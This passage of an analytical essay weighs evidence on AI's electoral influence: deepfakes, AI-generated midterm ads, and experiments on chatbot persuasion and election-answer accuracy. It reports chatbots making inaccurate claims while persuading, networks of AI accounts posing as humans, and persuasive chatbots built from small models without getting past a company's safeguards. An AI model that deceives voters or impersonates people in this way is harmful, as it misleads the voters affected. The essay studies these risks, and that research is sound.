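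To show that the recording decided the election, someone would need to estimate how many people heard it, believed it, and then changed their vote or stayed at home because of it, and find that the number was large enough to cover the gap between the parties. The popularity of Fico's message offers an ordinary explanation for the result. It doesn't rule out a decisive effect from the recording, since a fake can tip a close contest because many voters already find it plausible. But those who credit the deepfake have offered only its timing as evidence.

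### From few fakes to small effects

In their July 2025 paper, Simon and Altay concluded that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections" but leaves room for subtler influence. They argued that AI was not commonly used for political persuasion in 2024, which limits the effect it could have had, and that a catastrophic effect would have left clearer traces than anyone found. They also said that firm conclusions require much better data.

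Both had expected this in 2023, but a correct prediction doesn't measure the effect of deepfakes. There could also have been few deepfakes and no obvious upset if Daepp and colleagues were right that laws and concern for reputation were holding people back. In that case, the fakes might have worked well if people had made more of them.

The more important step in Simon and Altay's argument is that if AI content had swayed voters en masse, the polls would have differed from the results or turnout would have looked odd, and even imperfect data would have shown it. This is a sensible test for a large, late shift in opinion, but polls often miss by two or three points for ordinary reasons. The test would therefore miss an effect of half a point, which can decide a close race. A fake that appears two days before the vote, as in Slovakia, also leaves pollsters almost no time to ask about it.

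The test would also miss a slow effect. If AI content moved opinion gradually over six months, the final polls would already reflect the change and would still match the result. To detect it, researchers would have to find shifts during the campaign that nothing else explained, which is hard because many other things move opinion during a campaign. The absence of polling surprises is therefore a good reason to reject the most dramatic forecasts for 2024, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects.

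Indonesia's election is an example of how AI might influence voters more subtly. NPR (2024) reported that the political party Golkar used AI to recreate Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, in a video endorsing its candidates. His son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, who had Golkar's support, won the presidency soon afterwards. Prabowo is a former general accused of human rights abuses, and his campaign had also used AI-generated cartoon avatars to make him look likeable. The Suharto video could stir some nostalgia even in viewers who knew he was dead, so a count of deceptive fakes would miss any effect it had. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that propaganda of this kind is old, and that drawing a cartoon for a presidential campaign was never expensive.

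The same NPR report describes a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people gave up. This effect is harder to dismiss by pointing to the price of a cartoon, but it's also much harder to measure. Simon and Altay would count it among the effects their evidence can't exclude.

### The 2026 midterms

One part of their case, that generative AI was used too rarely to have large effects, quickly went out of date. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the public. By the following summer, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described AI attack ads as everywhere, with candidates placed in compromising scenes that never happened.

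The best figures come from a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising. By May they had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, on which about $20 million had been spent. By early September they had found at least 164, and spending had reached almost $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October they had found 220 (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Final spending was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

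The multiple is so large because the starting point was about $50,000. All political advertising for the cycle had passed $7 billion by 29 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI ads took less than 3% of the money. The true share is higher, because many uses of AI leave no visible sign and no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose them. The researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and checked suspicious footage themselves, and in September 69% of the ads on their list had no disclaimer. Disclaimers might not have helped much anyway, since voters typically don't notice them, according to research mentioned in an NPR report by Jackson (2026).

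Many of these ads were not misinformation in any useful sense. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads in which Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, fought as a gladiator. Both lost. The $187 million therefore measures campaigns' adoption of AI rather than the scale of deception. It also covers only advertising, so it excludes anything private individuals or foreign governments posted for free.

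The ads against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, came much closer to deception. In March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released a realistic AI-generated video of him reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the label "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a lower corner, and that the fake Talarico paused to add "So true. So true." Talarico had never filmed the video or made that remark. An actor could have performed the same script, which is why the researcher Brennen, in Jackson's report, wants lawmakers to regulate deception whatever tool produces it.

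Later ads portrayed Talarico as a radical who defaced Bibles. He answered with an ad in which he walked past rows of televisions showing the attacks and denied each one (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Another of his ads ended with the words "Made by humans, not AI." In November he beat his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton.

NPR's post-election report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), names Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. After heavy losses up and down the ballot, Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had plenty left to try. The claim that the ads didn't sway voters relies on those losses and on the strategists' view of them. Their view deserves some weight because people who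 make ads for a living have little reason to admit that the ads failed, but a strategist who has just lost may prefer to blame inexperience with a new tool rather than the candidate or the message.

The losses are weak evidence about whether the AI ads worked. Suppose the ads gained Paxton one point while his party's unpopularity lost him six. He would lose, just as he would if the ads had done nothing or had lost him a point too. And because Republicans paid for nearly all the AI ads, comparing candidates who used AI with those who didn't mostly means comparing Republicans with Democrats in a bad year for Republicans. Comparing Republicans with one another would be fairer, though campaigns that expect to lose may also be more willing to risk trying something new.

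The midterms showed that a candidate can win despite AI attack ads, since the candidate they targeted most won. This goes further than the evidence from 2024, when one could still say that AI fakes had failed to find an audience. In the midterms, campaigns paid to put the ads in front of voters.

The ads may even have hurt the people who paid for them. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that distrust of AI was the one thing left and right seemed to agree on, and that Paxton might have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotes. In the same article, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor warned that an ad's emotional effect can persist even when voters know the ad is synthetic. If both are right, a voter could resent an ad for using AI and still think slightly worse of its target.

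Only a controlled comparison could separate these effects. Researchers would randomly assign people to see an attack made with AI, the same attack made without it, or neither, and then ask them all how they planned to vote. The closest study from the campaign season, reported by Greenwood (2026) in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, found that consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads to AI-generated ones. But Simon and Altay note that people give better ratings to political messages they already agree with, so ratings are an unreliable guide to whether a message changed anybody's mind.

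Some of these ads may not have been meant mainly to win votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, based on Pratt's campaign, that such videos mostly circulate among online influencers who already support the candidate, and bring in followers and donations from far outside the city holding the election. This would explain why campaigns kept buying AI ads without evidence that the ads won votes, and it fits the view that political content mainly reaches people who already want it.

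## Whether tailored messages and chatbots change minds

Campaigns bought political advertising long before they used AI to make it, and political scientists have studied its effects for years. *Misinformation reloaded?* draws on such research to argue that persuasion is difficult and that tailoring a message to its reader adds little. The starkest result is still from 2017, when Kalla and Broockman combined 40 American field experiments and found an average effect of zero. Nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero.

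An average estimate of zero doesn't rule out an effect too small for the experiments to detect. Simon and Altay also cite a much bigger test by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 ads each over eight months. The campaign produced only small differences in turnout. Allcott and colleagues (2025) instead removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or how much people liked the candidates. But this removed both parties' ads at once, so ads from one side alone might still have had an effect.

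Tailoring could in principle make a weak message stronger. In 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts compared microtargeted political messages written by the language model GPT-4 with untargeted ones. The messages persuaded people, but the microtargeted ones were no more persuasive overall. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached much the same conclusion about controversial issues in the United States. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, however, describes microtargeting as effective in a variety of settings and reports that most scholars are convinced of its power. The disagreement may come partly from method, since Simon and Altay point out that effects are much larger when researchers ask people how persuasive a message seems than when they measure whether opinions changed.

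The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They gave some chatbots information about the user, such as the user's starting opinion and, in some versions, age, gender and party. This raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising raised it by more than one point. Tailoring helps, but so little that a smaller study could easily miss it, so the 2023 paper was close to right. But the comparison only covers information supplied in advance, and even the chatbots without a profile could respond to whatever the user typed.

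### Arguing with a chatbot

The 2023 paper discussed AI persuasion almost entirely in terms of one-way messages. The exception was a footnote about chatbots that might befriend people on social media while posing as real people. The paper did not cover ordinary conversations with chatbots, whose persuasive effects researchers have since tested on tens of thousands of people.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then had three rounds of written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which took about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model argued against the theory and answered each person's evidence. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief fell 16.8 points more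 in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, the effect had not faded significantly.

Those are the figures as first published. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. In the corrected data, the main analyses cover 2,044 people, and belief still fell by about 20% overall.

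The chatbot was talking people out of false beliefs, mostly with facts. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The result also complicates the demand argument, because eight minutes of evidence should have done very little if people believed conspiracy theories only because they wanted to. Some apparent demand for misinformation may be a shortage of good answers to specific doubts. Motives still mattered, since the effect was only about 6 points among people who rated the theory as most important to them.

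Simon and Altay were cautiously optimistic that chatbots cannot argue people into falsehoods as easily as out of them. They noted that the chatbot in the conspiracy study did not reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and suggested that models may persuade best when the evidence supports their claims. But they conceded that a model can cherry-pick facts to support a dubious position.

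The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are less reassuring. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. A month after the conversations with one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

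The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, rather than tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This strategy also reduced accuracy. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive set-ups made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average set-up made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

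The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. Either way, participants heard false claims they hadn't gone looking for, since they had only agreed to talk about politics. The 2023 account of supply and demand doesn't cover this kind of exposure to misinformation.

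A persuasive chatbot also doesn't require a leading company's best model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to choose among replies from a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without getting past a large company's safeguards.

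These were opinions about policies, and people may hold on to a preferred candidate more firmly. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland (Science Media Centre Spain, *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*). Brief chats moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai warned that such models can spread inaccuracies even when told to stay truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the experiments can't establish whether the shift would survive a real campaign.

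### Getting people to talk

Simon and Altay accept that chatbots can change opinions, but they object that researchers paid the participants and that it is unclear whether people would behave the same way outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results, since few people may choose to sit through a demanding political discussion with a chatbot.

The measured effects may also be inflated. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it. Conversation moved opinion 2.94 points more than the message did, an advantage of 41%, so the message alone moved it by about 7 points. Yet 754 real ads barely affected voters. Either a short message from GPT-4o is far more persuasive than a professional advertisement, or surveys overstate the effect of almost any message.

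The results in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) fit the second explanation. In the first experiment, 5,198 people talked to a chatbot about cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for it, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In the second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, a newer chatbot did no better than 30- to 60-second campaign ads. Ads of this kind hardly change votes in real campaigns, even though they can match a chatbot in a survey.

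Outside a survey, a conversation might still lose less of its effect than an ad does. People can ignore an ad while it plays, but someone who has typed several replies to a chatbot has at least paid attention. It is hard, though, to get people to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (less than 1%) typed two or more messages.

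A simple sum shows what this does to the total effect. Suppose 2% of voters have a conversation, and support among them shifts by 5 points, the amount that lasted five weeks in the tuition experiment. The whole electorate then moves by

0.02 × 5 = 0.1 point

To move it by half a point, 10% of voters would have to take part, with every chatbot pushing in the same direction.

Cost is harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how a campaign recruited people, compared with $100 for ordinary video ads. But they assumed that chatbots would keep their entire effect in the real world, while ads would keep only 1% of the effect measured in surveys, an imbalance they acknowledge. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked, and the median was 14%.

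With the median answer, a lasting effect of 5 points in the survey becomes 0.7 points in the field. At five cents per view, an ad would then cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots would cost roughly seven to ten times as much. Simon and Altay therefore have good reason to say that reaching people was the main obstacle in 2025, though nobody has a good estimate of how large it is.

### Voters who come to the chatbot

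Campaigns have to pay to reach people, but many people now open a chatbot on their own. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found 21% on a similar measure.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew counted people who reported having used a chatbot, while AP-NORC also counted those who planned to use AI, and people often don't follow through on plans. Respondents may also have taken "AI" to include the automatic summaries above search results, which some people wouldn't call a chatbot. But AP-NORC asked only about learning about a candidate or ballot issue, which is narrower than election information in general. Pew published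 its figure on 23 October, so it doesn't include people who looked something up in the last days before the vote. The share who actually used AI was probably between the two figures.

If chatbots shifted all of these people by 5 points in one direction, the electorate would move by 0.4 points on Pew's figure and by about 1 point on AP-NORC's. That is enough to decide a close race, and far more than the 0.1 points in the earlier calculation. But looking up a polling place is very different from arguing with a chatbot for nine minutes. Bode and Groome describe work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on two collections of real chatbot queries. Political questions made up between 5% and 18% of the queries, and users asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for.

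Outsiders also can't easily use these conversations to persuade anyone. When Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025, no AI company had announced plans to let political parties send targeted messages through its chatbot. They could not rule out that a company might slant its own chatbot, for political reasons or to please a government, but they expected any obvious slant to be discovered and provoke a backlash. Limited reach therefore constrains campaigns and foreign propagandists much more than the few companies whose chatbots people already use.

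Campaigns can build their own chatbots instead. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, says this practice is increasing and warns that the chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Voters may also resent the approach, and *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines the penalties that campaigns in the US and UK may face for using it. Participants imagined that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them about an issue, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot that adapted its arguments to their replies. Their reactions help show whether people would welcome such a message, but are a poor guide to whether people would answer it or whether those who answered would be persuaded.

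### Friends and strangers

Simon and Altay doubt that chatbots could change voters' minds by befriending them, because there is little evidence that even long-term romantic partners change each other's politics. People tend to choose partners who already agree with them, and when couples do grow more alike, argument doesn't seem to be the main cause.

The comparison with couples is fairly weak, because couples who agree from the start have little left to change. Their stability is little evidence of how a trusted companion who disagrees would affect someone. Spouses also seldom give each other two dozen checkable claims about tax policy in one evening, and the experiments changed opinions without any such relationship. Simon and Altay also make a better argument, that a companion chatbot will probably adapt to its user's views and so reinforce them more often than it changes them. This could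 still be harmful if the user already believes something false.

They add that people who become attached to chatbots still know the chatbots are artificial, which may limit the influence. But the footnote's scenario involved chatbots that pretend to be human. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues tested this by having some chatbots introduce themselves as another participant and others as an AI. The introduction made no difference to how persuasive the chatbots were, either immediately or five weeks later. Participants had only one conversation, however, and the researchers expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them. No experiment described here followed people through months of contact with a chatbot that had a political aim.

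Pretending to be human could matter more for starting a conversation. In a 2026 article in Science, Schroeder and colleagues warned about coordinated networks of AI-run accounts. Such accounts wouldn't need to invite anyone to talk to a chatbot, the step at which more than 99% of people dropped out of the Meta trial. They could reply to people who were already discussing politics online and believed they were talking to each other. Chen and colleagues' conversations cost about five cents each, so a million would cost around $50,000.

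This warning about what such networks could do is the most serious challenge to the claim that reach will remain a bottleneck, but it doesn't measure what they have done. The accounts would still have to escape detection and hold people's interest, and a few exchanges in a crowded thread may persuade much less than nine minutes of undivided attention.

### Wrong answers nobody intended

Chatbots can also mislead voters by accident, a concern the 2023 paper set aside. In February 2024, the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study found that five AI models often gave inaccurate answers about the American election. Simon and Altay replied that friends and relatives also get things wrong, and that people cope with this without dramatically changing their political views.

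By 2026 the answers were better but still included errors. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and AI search summaries on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Bode and Groome report that most answers were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If errors were independent, a voter who asked three such questions would have a 14% to 22% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

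Another test found that 14% of the answers seven chatbots gave in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the web. Chatbots did better with deliberate falsehoods. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice put election conspiracy theories to six chatbots, and Bode and Groome call the chatbots' rejection of those theories promising.

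The comparison with friends and relatives works for political opinions, where people have existing views to check a claim against, but it works less well for a voter registration deadline. People who ask a chatbot for the date usually don't know it, and a wrong answer can keep them from voting without changing their minds about anything. Low demand for misinformation doesn't protect them either, because they were looking for the correct date.
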